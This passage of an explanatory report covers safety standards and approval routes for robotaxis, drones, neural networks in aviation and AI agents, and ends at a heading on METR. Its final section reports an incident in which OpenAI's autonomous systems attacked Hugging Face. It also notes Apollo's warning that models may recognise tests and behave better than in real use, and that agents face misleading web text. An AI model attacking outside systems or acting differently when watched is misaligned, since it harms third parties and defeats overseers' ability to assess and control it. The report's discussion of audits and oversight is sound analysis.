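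When NHTSA granted that exemption, it announced several other measures in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. One lets the agency apply an exemption to vehicles built before the exemption took effect. This helped Zoox, which already had 105 vehicles. The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year had not limited Zoox, but it could matter much more to a company that wants to build tens of thousands. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2017 would eventually have raised the cap to 100,000, but the Senate never voted on its own version.

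NHTSA is also rewriting the standards. It has proposed changes to the rules on transmissions, windshields, tyre labels and brakes, and plans to revise those on mirrors, lighting and several other subjects. The brake proposal would remove the pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation. The agency says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once the revisions are complete.

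Tesla's Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but the company certified it as compliant with every applicable standard. Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), to determine how far the certification depended on Tesla's decisions that certain standards do not apply. Such an argument worked for seat belts in a vehicle without seats, but it is harder to make for a brake pedal because NHTSA told Zoox that foot controls were required.

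*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla has answered the agency's 21 questions, but that the public version of its reply contains no information. Outsiders therefore cannot judge Tesla's argument. If the certification stands, Tesla will have avoided both the wait for an exemption and the limit on the number of exempt vehicles.

### Why a conventional car needs no exemption

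A robotaxi based on an ordinary car keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, so it meets the same standards as the version sold to human drivers. No federal standard sets requirements for automated driving, and federal law lets a manufacturer add any feature to a compliant car unless it creates an unreasonable safety risk. Waymo, whose current fleet uses conventional vehicles, therefore needed no exemption, though states such as California have their own permits for robotaxis.

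This weakens the claim that missing standards slow approval. The Origin and the Zoox robotaxi were delayed by old standards that required particular equipment. No federal standard covers how well the software must drive, but that gap delayed neither vehicle, and it allowed conventional robotaxis to enter service without any federal test. The Cruise car that injured someone in October 2023 was one of these and had needed no federal exemption. At the time, the Origin was still waiting for permission to omit mirrors.

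The exemption process can give NHTSA more control over a vehicle than the agency would otherwise have. Under its exemption, Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops and keep its remote operators in the United States, and it may not sell the vehicles to the public, according to Carrier Management (2026). NHTSA can change these conditions or withdraw the exemption. A conventional robotaxi is subject to general crash reporting and recalls, but not to these conditions.

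The missing standard may still cause harm because states have written their own rules in its absence. By May 2021, 38 states had passed laws on automated vehicles. CSIS argues that differing state rules make it hard to build and test vehicles for a national market, but it does not estimate the cost. Even with its federal exemption, Zoox had to satisfy regulators in Nevada and California before it could charge passengers.

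### UL 4600

A standard for driverless cars, UL 4600, has existed in the United States since 2020. UL, a safety-standards organisation, developed it with Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety. The standard assumes that nobody supervises the driving. The third edition added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

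The standard requires the developer to write a safety case and lists the subjects it must cover. It includes long lists of prompts to remind engineers of hazards they might overlook. If a developer claims that its car detects pedestrians reliably, for example, it would have to explain in the safety case what counts as reliable, where the test data came from, whether the data included people in unusual clothing or using wheelchairs, and how it would find out after launch that the claim was wrong. Some prompts are mandatory, but the developer may set others aside if it gives a reason.

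UL 4600 also calls for both internal and independent assessment. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, experts on the development team assess the technical substance, while the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether its claims can be traced to evidence. A favourable report from the independent assessor therefore confirms that the company has made a complete argument, but is weaker evidence that an outsider has checked whether the car is safe.

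The standard leaves much for the developer to decide. It sets no maximum crash rate and no required number of test miles. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and design teams are expected to add to the lists of prompts. It leaves most cyber security details to other documents.

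UL wrote the standard for developers and their assessors, and expects committees to adapt it for other machines, including mining vehicles, farm vehicles and small drones. It is hard to know how many companies use it, because federal law does not require them to follow it, and those that do may assess themselves and need not publish the safety case. UL 4600 had no formal role in the exemption process. It had been available for almost two years when GM filed its petition for the Origin, but a good safety case for the driving software would not have resolved NHTSA's questions about mirrors and wipers.

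### Whether standards can come too early

Some people in the industry would rather have no standard than a premature one, because they worry that a committee will write today's immature designs into the rules. The brake pedal requirement shows that the danger is real. It made sense for human drivers but became an obstacle for driverless cars, and NHTSA did not propose removing it for automated cars until June 2026. CSIS argues more broadly that prescriptive regulation sacrifices innovation.

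Early standards may also favour incumbents. Large manufacturers can send engineers to committee meetings for years and pay for audits of their safety management. American law already gives incumbents an advantage, since 2015 allowing manufacturers that existed before December of that year to test uncertified vehicles on public roads. Nuro became a manufacturer in 2018, so it needed either a compliant vehicle or an exemption before it could test on a public road.

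Koopman responds to the first worry, that rules could freeze designs, by saying that a safety case can set demands on the developer's argument without dictating the technology. One company can rely on cameras alone and another can add laser sensors, as long as each justifies its choice. This is a good answer, but it helps small companies less. They may choose any design but still have to employ people who can write and maintain a long safety case.

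Rules that set required results also leave the design open. The cut-in formula in Regulation 157 does not mention cameras, radar or brake pedals, so a new kind of sensor could pass the same test. Such a rule can still fix the permitted use too early. The 60-kilometre-an-hour limit was out of date almost as soon as the regulation took effect, but governments replaced it within two years. That is a small drawback compared with having no route to approval.

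The United States could not easily adopt the safety-case approach as a federal standard. The law requires these standards to "be stated in objective terms", and courts enforce this strictly, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Deciding whether a safety case is convincing takes judgement, unlike measuring a stopping distance. The SELF DRIVE Act would still require a safety case, which manufacturers could certify themselves. A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026.

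In July 2026, NHTSA announced $5 million for a three-year consortium to gather data for the first American performance standards for automated driving. The agency would then have to turn the results into a rule, so a binding standard seems unlikely before 2029. Until then, companies can keep adding conventional robotaxis to their fleets with no federal limit on the number.

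## Drones and learning software in aviation

American drone operators have applied for waivers thousands of times, while American carmakers have filed only a handful of exemption petitions for driverless vehicles. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires pilots of small drones to keep them in sight, and waives that rule for one applicant at a time. In 2025 it proposed a general rule that would replace many of these waivers.

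Aviation's software standard also has a gap. It works well for programs that engineers write line by line, but its main method fails for neural networks, which get their behaviour from training.

### Waivers to fly out of sight

Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rule for drones under 55 pounds, requires the pilot to watch the drone and the surrounding airspace. An operator who wants to inspect 30 miles of power line can post observers along the route or seek a waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). A waiver applicant has to explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft, but Part 107 does not specify what share of those aircraft it must detect. The FAA explained in the Federal Register (2026) that it has to grant such relief because existing rules were "designed to apply to traditional, manned aircraft".

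The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FAA had refused 73 percent of requests for operational waivers, according to *Audit Reports*. In fiscal years 2019 to 2021, the agency received 17,098 requests under Part 107, approved 3,492 and denied 10,712, according to DroneVideos' *New GAO Report Cites Major Obstacles to FAA Approval of Drone Flights*. These figures cover every kind of Part 107 waiver, so they do not show the refusal rate for BVLOS flights alone.

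A high refusal rate could mean that the flights were dangerous or that applicants did not know what to prove. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found some support for the second explanation. It concluded that applicants would supply better information if the FAA explained more clearly how to meet its requirements. The FAA then produced a video and a list of guiding questions, but GAO found that the FAA still lacked clear guidance on how it reviews requests.

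Approvals have since risen sharply, though no single set of figures covers the whole period. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows* reports a trade association's count for 2024. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) summarises a later audit by the inspector general. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) gives a more recent total, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites FAA figures for police and fire departments.

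| Period | What the source counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to April 2025 | Waivers for public safety drones that fly to emergency calls | 976 | EFF |
| 2024 | Part 107 waivers of all kinds | 809 | Inside Unmanned Systems |
| 2024 | Part 107 waivers for BVLOS flights | 203 | Inside Unmanned Systems |
| Up to October 2024 | BVLOS waivers, held by 134 operators | 190 | McNabb |
| Up to December 2025 | BVLOS waivers for companies, public agencies and individuals | Over 1,000 | GAO |
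| April 2025 to February 2026 | Public safety agencies that received waivers under Part 91, the general flight rules | Over 1,000 | EFF |

The totals differ partly because public agencies can obtain waivers under Part 91 instead of Part 107, and some counts probably leave those out. McNabb also reports that BVLOS approvals rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. These approvals cannot be waivers, because the same audit counted only 190 waivers by October 2024.

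FAA approvals for drone operations have become faster. In 2023 the FAA introduced a template for police and fire departments that cut their approval time from over six months to a few days, according to DroneXL's *FAA updates drone waivers* (2023). It simplified the process again in April 2025. Companies that deliver packages need an air carrier certificate, and McNabb reports that the average time to get one fell from 2.5 years to between six and eight months. The FAA has also begun using AI to process Part 107 waivers, according to its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026).

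### What operators did with their permission

The inspector general examined BEYOND, a programme in which the FAA worked with eight lead participants to move from waivers towards flights under established rules. McNabb reports that the participants made more than 44,000 flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS), but fewer than 763 of them, about 2 percent, without a visual observer. On the rest, somebody else watched the airspace for the pilot. Having to pay observers along the route takes away much of what an operator could save by flying BVLOS under a waiver.

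The flight data have weaknesses. Two participants accounted for 95 percent of the BVLOS flights, so the programme's experience was narrower than its size implies. The FAA's records for two other partnership programmes showed no flights without observers, but Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports that one operator told the auditors it had made such flights.

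All eight lead participants cited technological challenges and the lack of a traffic management system for drones as obstacles. A new rule would not by itself solve the technological problems or create a traffic management system, although it could give companies a reason to invest in both. Daleo (2026) reports in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* that a second phase of BEYOND is examining flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

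### Coping or held back

The growth in waivers shows that the FAA can cope without a general rule when many applicants want to do similar things. The template serves some of the purposes of a standard, because a police department that uses it knows what to submit and the FAA does not have to analyse each request from scratch. Approval took over six months before the template existed and a few days afterwards, under the same Part 107 rules, so the lack of a published procedure probably caused more of the delay than the lack of a new regulation.

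The system works less well for new kinds of operation and large delivery networks. Waiver counts leave out companies that never applied, and they count a police drone that flies twice a month the same as a fleet that flies all day. The trade association estimates that the FAA approved 19 percent of requests in 2024, up from 9 percent in 2023. The association represents companies that want a new rule, but rates this low would be surprising if applicants knew what evidence was enough.

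Some operators already have more freedom under their waivers than the proposed rule would give them, so a badly drafted rule could leave them worse off than no rule. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that existing waivers allow flights in dense cities without the limits on area and fleet size in the proposed permits. Experts quoted there wanted the new framework to allow at least as much as the waivers do.

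### Part 108 and its consensus standards

An advisory committee convened by the FAA in June 2021 produced 70 recommendations for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Congress later told the FAA to propose a rule by September 2024, and the FAA did so eleven months late, on 7 August 2025. The proposal, Part 108, covers drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, and fly at or below 400 feet. Operators would need a permit for lower-risk work or a certificate for larger or riskier operations. In either case, they would also need approval of the area where they fly.

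Part 108 would also exempt these drones from traditional airworthiness certification, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. The FAA would instead accept them on the basis of industry consensus standards. Perkins Coie's *FAA Proposes New Rule To Normalize Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* calls such a standard a "means of compliance", an accepted way to show that a product meets a legal requirement.

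Suppose the regulation requires a drone to behave predictably when it loses its control link. A standards committee would write a test, which might involve cutting the link at several points in the flight and measuring how far the drone strays. If the FAA accepted the test, a manufacturer could run it and file the results with a declaration of compliance. The committee could revise the test as technology changed, without a change to the regulation.

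The arrangement depends on good standards and honest declarations. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* warns that without clear outside assessment or consistent benchmarks, operators may doubt whether a declaration proves that a drone is safe. American carmakers also certify their own vehicles, but against standards that the federal government writes.

The hardest dispute is about aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Most BVLOS waivers rely on a receiver that picks up ADS-B, a signal many manned aircraft use to broadcast theirs. Gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters may legally fly without ADS-B. Under the proposal, drones would generally have priority over these aircraft, except near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. A glider pilot might therefore have to give way to a drone that is hard to see.

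CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* objects that the proposal uses population density to help decide where drones must detect aircraft that are not broadcasting. Density indicates how many people a falling drone might hit, but it is a poor guide to the chance of meeting a crop duster. CSIS would require detection equipment wherever such encounters are a real risk. Drone manufacturers reply that the technology is expensive and unproven, and some would rather have more manned aircraft carry transmitters.

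More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed who should give way. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the question for comment for 14 days in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). It asked whether an existing standard, DO-282C, would suit cheaper portable transmitters, and how soon manufacturers could supply them once a standard was approved. Part 108 could therefore take effect before part of its safety system has an approved standard. Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports another 800 comments from this round.

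An executive order required a final rule within 240 days of the proposal, which meant by 2 April 2026 according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). The White House began reviewing the final text on 10 July. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *BVLOS Rule Will Be Starting Point, Not Finish Line* expect that large-scale commercial flights will require more than the rule.

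### SORA, step by step

Many other countries still judge complex drone flights individually but use a common method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, developed it and released version 2.5 in 2024. The six-level method that Australia's regulator uses is a form of SORA.

Suppose a health service wants to carry blood samples from a rural clinic to a laboratory. Its drone is 2.5 metres across, flies at up to 30 metres a second and stays 100 metres above farmland and villages. The most populated part of the route has 300 people per square kilometre. The applicant works through ten steps:

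1. **Describe the operation.** The health service sets out the route, the aircraft, the crew and the emergency procedures.
2. **Find the initial ground risk.** A table combines the drone's size and speed with the population density. This flight scores 5.
3. **Reduce the ground risk.** The service shows that most people on the route are indoors, which takes off one point, and fits a tested parachute, which takes off another. The final score is 3.
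4. **Find the initial air risk.** Low flight in uncontrolled rural airspace falls into class b, on a scale from a to d.
5. **Reduce the air risk by planning.** The service could restrict the route or the hours, but in this case it accepts class b.
6. **Plan how to avoid other aircraft in flight.** For class b, the drone's system has to leave no more than about two-thirds of the collision risk that would exist without it.
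7. **Find the overall level.** A ground score of 3 and air class b give level II, on a scale from I to VI.
8. **Contain the drone.** The service shows that a failure is unlikely to carry it into a more crowded area nearby.
9. **Meet the safety objectives.** Level II determines how good the training, maintenance and equipment must be, and how strong the evidence for each.
10. **Submit the file.** The authority checks the evidence and decides.

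The ground-risk scores come from a calculation in powers of ten. The expected number of people hit per flight hour is roughly

λ × A × D × m

where λ is the rate at which the operator loses control of the drone, A is the area a crash would endanger, D is the population density, and m is the share of the risk that remains after the reductions. For a drone of this size, A is about 65 square metres, and D is 0.0003 people per square metre. Each one-point reduction represents a cut of about 90 percent, so two of them make m equal to 0.01. Level II corresponds to losing control about once in 100 hours. The result is about two people hit per million flight hours, close to the method's target of one death per million.

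Without the parachute or the credit for people indoors, the ground score would stay at 5 and the flight would be at level IV. The operator would then be allowed to lose control only about once in 10,000 hours, which gives the same result of two per million. By the formula for failure-free trials, demonstrating the level II rate through flight tests alone would take about 300 hours, and the level IV rate about 30,000. The EU's aviation regulator would also normally be involved in checking the drone's design for a level IV operation.

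SORA makes decisions more consistent because two officials with the same map and aircraft should start with the same score. They may still disagree about the evidence. One might average the population over a large square and get a density of 300, while the other uses a small square around a village and gets 600, which would add a point to the score. They could also disagree about how many test drops are enough to show that a parachute works. With SORA, they can at least see which step caused the disagreement.

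Most level II objectives concern the operator and the aircraft as a whole, and a declaration is enough for many of them. At levels V and VI, European rules require a type certificate, as for a manned aircraft, and the assessor has to examine the software in detail.

### How DO-178C traces software

The usual standard for that examination is DO-178C, called ED-12C in Europe. The FAA accepts it as a means of compliance, and applicants may propose another method but rarely do. The amount of work depends on what a software failure could cause. Level A software, whose failure could destroy the aircraft, must meet 71 objectives, while level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, must meet 26.

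Tracing connects these objectives. Suppose an autopilot has to disconnect when the pilot pulls hard on the controls. Engineers make this requirement more exact by specifying that the autopilot must disconnect if the force stays above 110 newtons for 0.2 seconds. A programmer writes the code, and a tester tries forces just above and below 110 newtons, held for slightly more and slightly less than 0.2 seconds. The team records the links in both directions, so an assessor can start with the requirement and find its code and tests, or start with any line of code and find out why it is there.

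The team then measures which parts of the program the tests ran. If a line never ran, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line does not belong in the program. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The autopilot's decision has two conditions, force and time, so three tests are enough. Both conditions are true in the first test, only the force condition is true in the second, and only the time condition is true in the third.

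### Why a neural network defeats the tracing

A neural network might find the runway in a camera image so that an aircraft can line up to land. Its code repeatedly multiplies inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results, and replaces any negative total with zero. A handful of images could therefore exercise every line and branch of the code, but this 100 percent coverage would provide almost no information about whether the network can recognise a wet runway at dusk.

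A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights. There may be millions of them, and training sets them all together, so an assessor cannot trace a single weight to a requirement. DO-178C has rules for data that affect a program's behaviour, such as a table of engine limits, but an engineer can check each value in that table against a known correct value, which no single weight has.

Under DO-178C, the most detailed software requirements must let a programmer write the code without further information. Nobody can describe a runway's appearance that completely, so engineers use a neural network. The training images partly serve as a specification, but they do not state what the network should do with other images. Retraining the network to fix one fault can also change every weight, so engineers cannot confine the new tests to one part of the program.

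Mathematical proof can help with small networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked networks that advise a drone how to avoid a collision. It proved that some of the networks behaved correctly over whole ranges of positions and speeds, and found a counterexample to another property. Each network had only 300 units that replace negative values with zero, and five inputs with a clear physical meaning. A network that reads camera images has far more inputs, and no formula defines which images contain a runway.

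### The joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324

SAE International, a US-based standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation electronics, formed a joint committee on this problem in 2019. The committee has been drafting a standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, for machine learning in aircraft and in ground systems such as air traffic control. It adds a process for the learned part of a system and keeps DO-178C for ordinary code.

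Engineers first set requirements for the function and define the conditions in which it will work. They then derive requirements for the data, train the model and test it. Next, they freeze the trained model and record its exact structure and weights in a description that programmers use as their specification. From this point an assessor can again use the old tracing method, checking that every operation and weight aboard the aircraft matches the description. The evidence that the frozen model serves its original purpose is largely statistical.

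The first edition of the standard, still a draft at the end of 2025, covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only when training ends before approval. It excludes models that keep learning in service or learn by trial and error.

### The European agency's proposals

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its version of this process learning assurance. It developed the idea with the Swiss company Daedalean, partly by studying a network that finds runways, and published guidance in stages before proposing formal rules. For the runway network, an applicant would have to produce several kinds of evidence:

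- **Operating conditions.** The applicant defines the range of weather, light, distance, camera angle and runway type in which the network will work.
- **Data.** The images have to be accurate, correctly labelled and representative of those conditions, with separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
- **Training.** The applicant records how it chose and trained the model, so that an assessor can follow the decisions.
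- **Performance.** Tests show how well the model handles new images and whether small changes, such as glare or a dirty lens, upset it.
- **Installation.** Further tests check that the model still performs properly after engineers compress it or move it to the aircraft's computer.
- **Use.** Pilots get the information they need to understand and supervise the system, and the operator monitors it in service.

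If each of the five operating conditions has four settings, the training data must cover 1,024 combinations, and rare ones such as snow at dusk on a sloping runway may have few images. If the network finds the runway in all 10,000 independent images of a performance test, its true miss rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. Regulators generally want failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An applicant would therefore need an independent safeguard, such as a conventional program that checks the network's answers against satellite positioning and rejects bad ones.

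EASA's 2024 guidance covered supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without known answers. It left out trial-and-error learning and any model that continues to learn in service. It also covered only systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A drone that learned to fly by trial and error in a simulator and operates without human supervision falls outside the guidance for both reasons.

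In November 2025 EASA turned this work into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with comments due by February 2026. The proposal is also EASA's response to the EU's AI Act, which leaves the detailed requirements for AI in aircraft to aviation law. NPA 2025-07 sets out a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply it to particular parts of aviation.

Without a finished standard, a company that wants to certify a learned function negotiates special conditions with the regulator for its own product. A published process would make those negotiations shorter and more predictable, but a neural network that controlled a landing would still need a safeguard.

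## AI agents: audits and legal duties ahead of the standards

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by operating other software. Its job is much less tightly defined than that of a network that finds runways, which does one thing and which its maker can freeze before anyone approves it. If a user asks an agent to keep a workshop stocked with spare parts, it reads the stock records, works out what is running low, searches suppliers' websites, places an order, reads the confirmation and decides what to do next. It repeats this cycle until it judges the job finished, and nobody writes the sequence of steps in advance.

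Testing an agent's single answers is a poor guide to how well it will do a whole job. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects an error will complete only about 60 percent of 50-step orders without a mistake. Real agents correct some errors, but one early mistake can also cause several later ones. Testers therefore have to run complete orders many times, on websites that change and sometimes contain text intended to mislead the agent.

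Neither the EU nor the United States requires a regulator to approve the workshop agent before sale, so a missing standard cannot delay its approval. The lack of standards mainly affects the people who have to oversee agents. Lawmakers have set duties, and AI companies have agreed to audits, before any recognised body has decided how to test an agent or what result is good enough.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

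ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is the main international standard for managing AI and resembles ISO 9001, the standard for managing quality. A company has to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and the effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects from data to suppliers. A certifier then checks whether the company does all this. The certificate covers how the company manages AI and does not show that a particular agent passed a test.

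Suppose two companies use the workshop agent. One requires a manager to approve any spending above €500. The other sets no limit because its managers assessed the risk and accepted it. Both could hold a certificate if they documented their reasoning and reviewed it regularly. Neither would have to run the agent a set number of times or measure how often it ordered the wrong part.

The committee wrote the standard for any organisation that makes or uses AI, and a spending limit that suits a workshop would not suit a hospital. A related vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines "AI agent" and sets out levels of automation, from none to full autonomy, but does not specify which level suits which task. A company therefore has to decide how much independence to give its agent through its own risk assessment.

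### Harmonised standards under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An agent that filters job applications falls into this group, while the workshop agent normally would not. The maker of the recruitment agent must manage its risks, keep logs, and design it so that human overseers can override its decisions or stop it. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. Once the Official Journal cites one of these standards, makers who follow it gain the same presumption of conformity as with ISO 10218.

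A maker can comply without a standard, but it then has to argue from the wording of the Act, and an authority may later disagree. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment software, the maker carries out the assessment itself whether or not a standard exists. But makers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or a substitute text from the Commission. Otherwise an outside body must assess the system, so a missing standard adds a step before sale.

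The committees have run well behind the original timetable.

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission formally requests the standards |
| 30 April 2025 | The original deadline for the standards passes |
| 2 August 2026 | The original date for duties on stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 19 October 2026 | The Commission announces the first citation of an AI standard in the Official Journal |
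| 2 December 2027 | The new date for duties on stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2028 | The new date for high-risk AI that forms part of regulated products |

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards by letting delayed drafts skip the final formal vote if the earlier ballot succeeded. A month later the Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties only once standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the member states turned those into fixed dates. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the change gave makers of stand-alone systems another 16 months but left the duties intact. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

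The first standard cited was EN 18286, on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. If the original date had stood, makers would have had to meet the high-risk duties for eleven weeks before any harmonised standard was available. Even then they would have had only this one, which covers things such as a company's procedures for design, testing and reporting incidents. The recruitment agent's maker could use the standard to show that it has a testing procedure, but would still need a way to show that the agent rejects few suitable people, or that a recruiter can realistically supervise it.

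Here the missing standards delayed the law while the products stayed on sale, almost the reverse of what happened to the Origin robotaxi. Makers gained time to prepare, and job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the committees are late again.

The standards also affect people who have no seat on the committees, for example by setting how much bias a recruitment system may show. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission, which chooses the organisations that write the standards, to make their development more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

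### Whether the European drafts cover agents

The Act applies to agents, since its definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", but it has no separate rules for them. The Commission's 2023 request for standards, made when few companies sold agents, does not list them as a subject either. The closest draft standard covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

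Oversight would need more detail for an agent than for a program that only gives advice. If the recruitment agent takes 600 actions a day and a recruiter must approve each one, the recruiter has 48 seconds per action in an eight-hour day without breaks. If the recruiter approves only rejections, somebody has to decide whether an unanswered email or an interview offered at an impossible time counts as a rejection. A useful standard would help a maker decide which actions need approval beforehand, which need only a log entry, and how to test whether tired reviewers still catch errors.

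Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required makers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty applies to many agents. If the workshop agent phones a supplier, the supplier should know that the caller is a machine. The rule is simple enough to follow without a technical standard, and the EU did not postpone it.

### Six American companies and their auditors

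In the United States, the push for audits came from voluntary pledges after a series of incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord with four commitments and no dates. They agreed on dates on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

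By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The White House wants controls that keep models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

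The auditors could therefore start a month before they have a standard to audit against. That gap matters little, since they could spend it learning how the company works. The word "internal" is a larger problem because, on a plain reading, it lets each company write the minimum standard that its own auditor will apply. A company could set an easy standard and meet it, and a reader of two favourable audits would not know whether they measured the same thing.

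The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Still, an auditor with access to a company's systems may find problems that nobody had thought to cover in a standard, though the likelihood depends on the terms of access.

### Terms of access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Type approval for cars is based on the assumption that the danger begins when customers drive them, but an agent can cause harm while its maker is still training it or using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot see by examining the model.

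Apollo, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, also warns that a model may recognise a test. The model might then behave better than it would in a real job, so even thousands of test jobs without a harmful action would be weak evidence of its failure rate in service. Apollo has an interest in promoting embedded work because it does such work, but the argument does not depend on who carries out the assessment.

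Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident examiners at large banks. It wants evaluators to have expertise and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope.

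Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the OpenAI agreements, so readers can compare the terms in some detail.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
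| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
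| Other publication terms | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may say whether a redaction was justified | Apollo may use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo establishes it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because part of the case for embedding assessors is that some dangers arise before release. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them. It is taking no payment, which avoids the conflict of interest of classification societies that depend on the shipowners they judge. It also acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like".

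OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used that phrase in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

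The lack of a standard is a weak explanation for the narrower access, because Anthropic had no standard either when it gave METR more access. How much each company was willing to concede seems to have mattered more. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's text on minimum operating conditions, is a partial standard. Transluce plans to use it to document its working conditions, which will help readers judge how free the assessors were, but AEF-1 does not define a safe agent.

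The four assessors also do different jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and considers it close to contract work. METR, by contrast, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. If a company counted one of these arrangements as its "external auditor" under the accord, the amount of scrutiny would depend heavily on which one it chose.

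### METR's judgement without an agreed criterion

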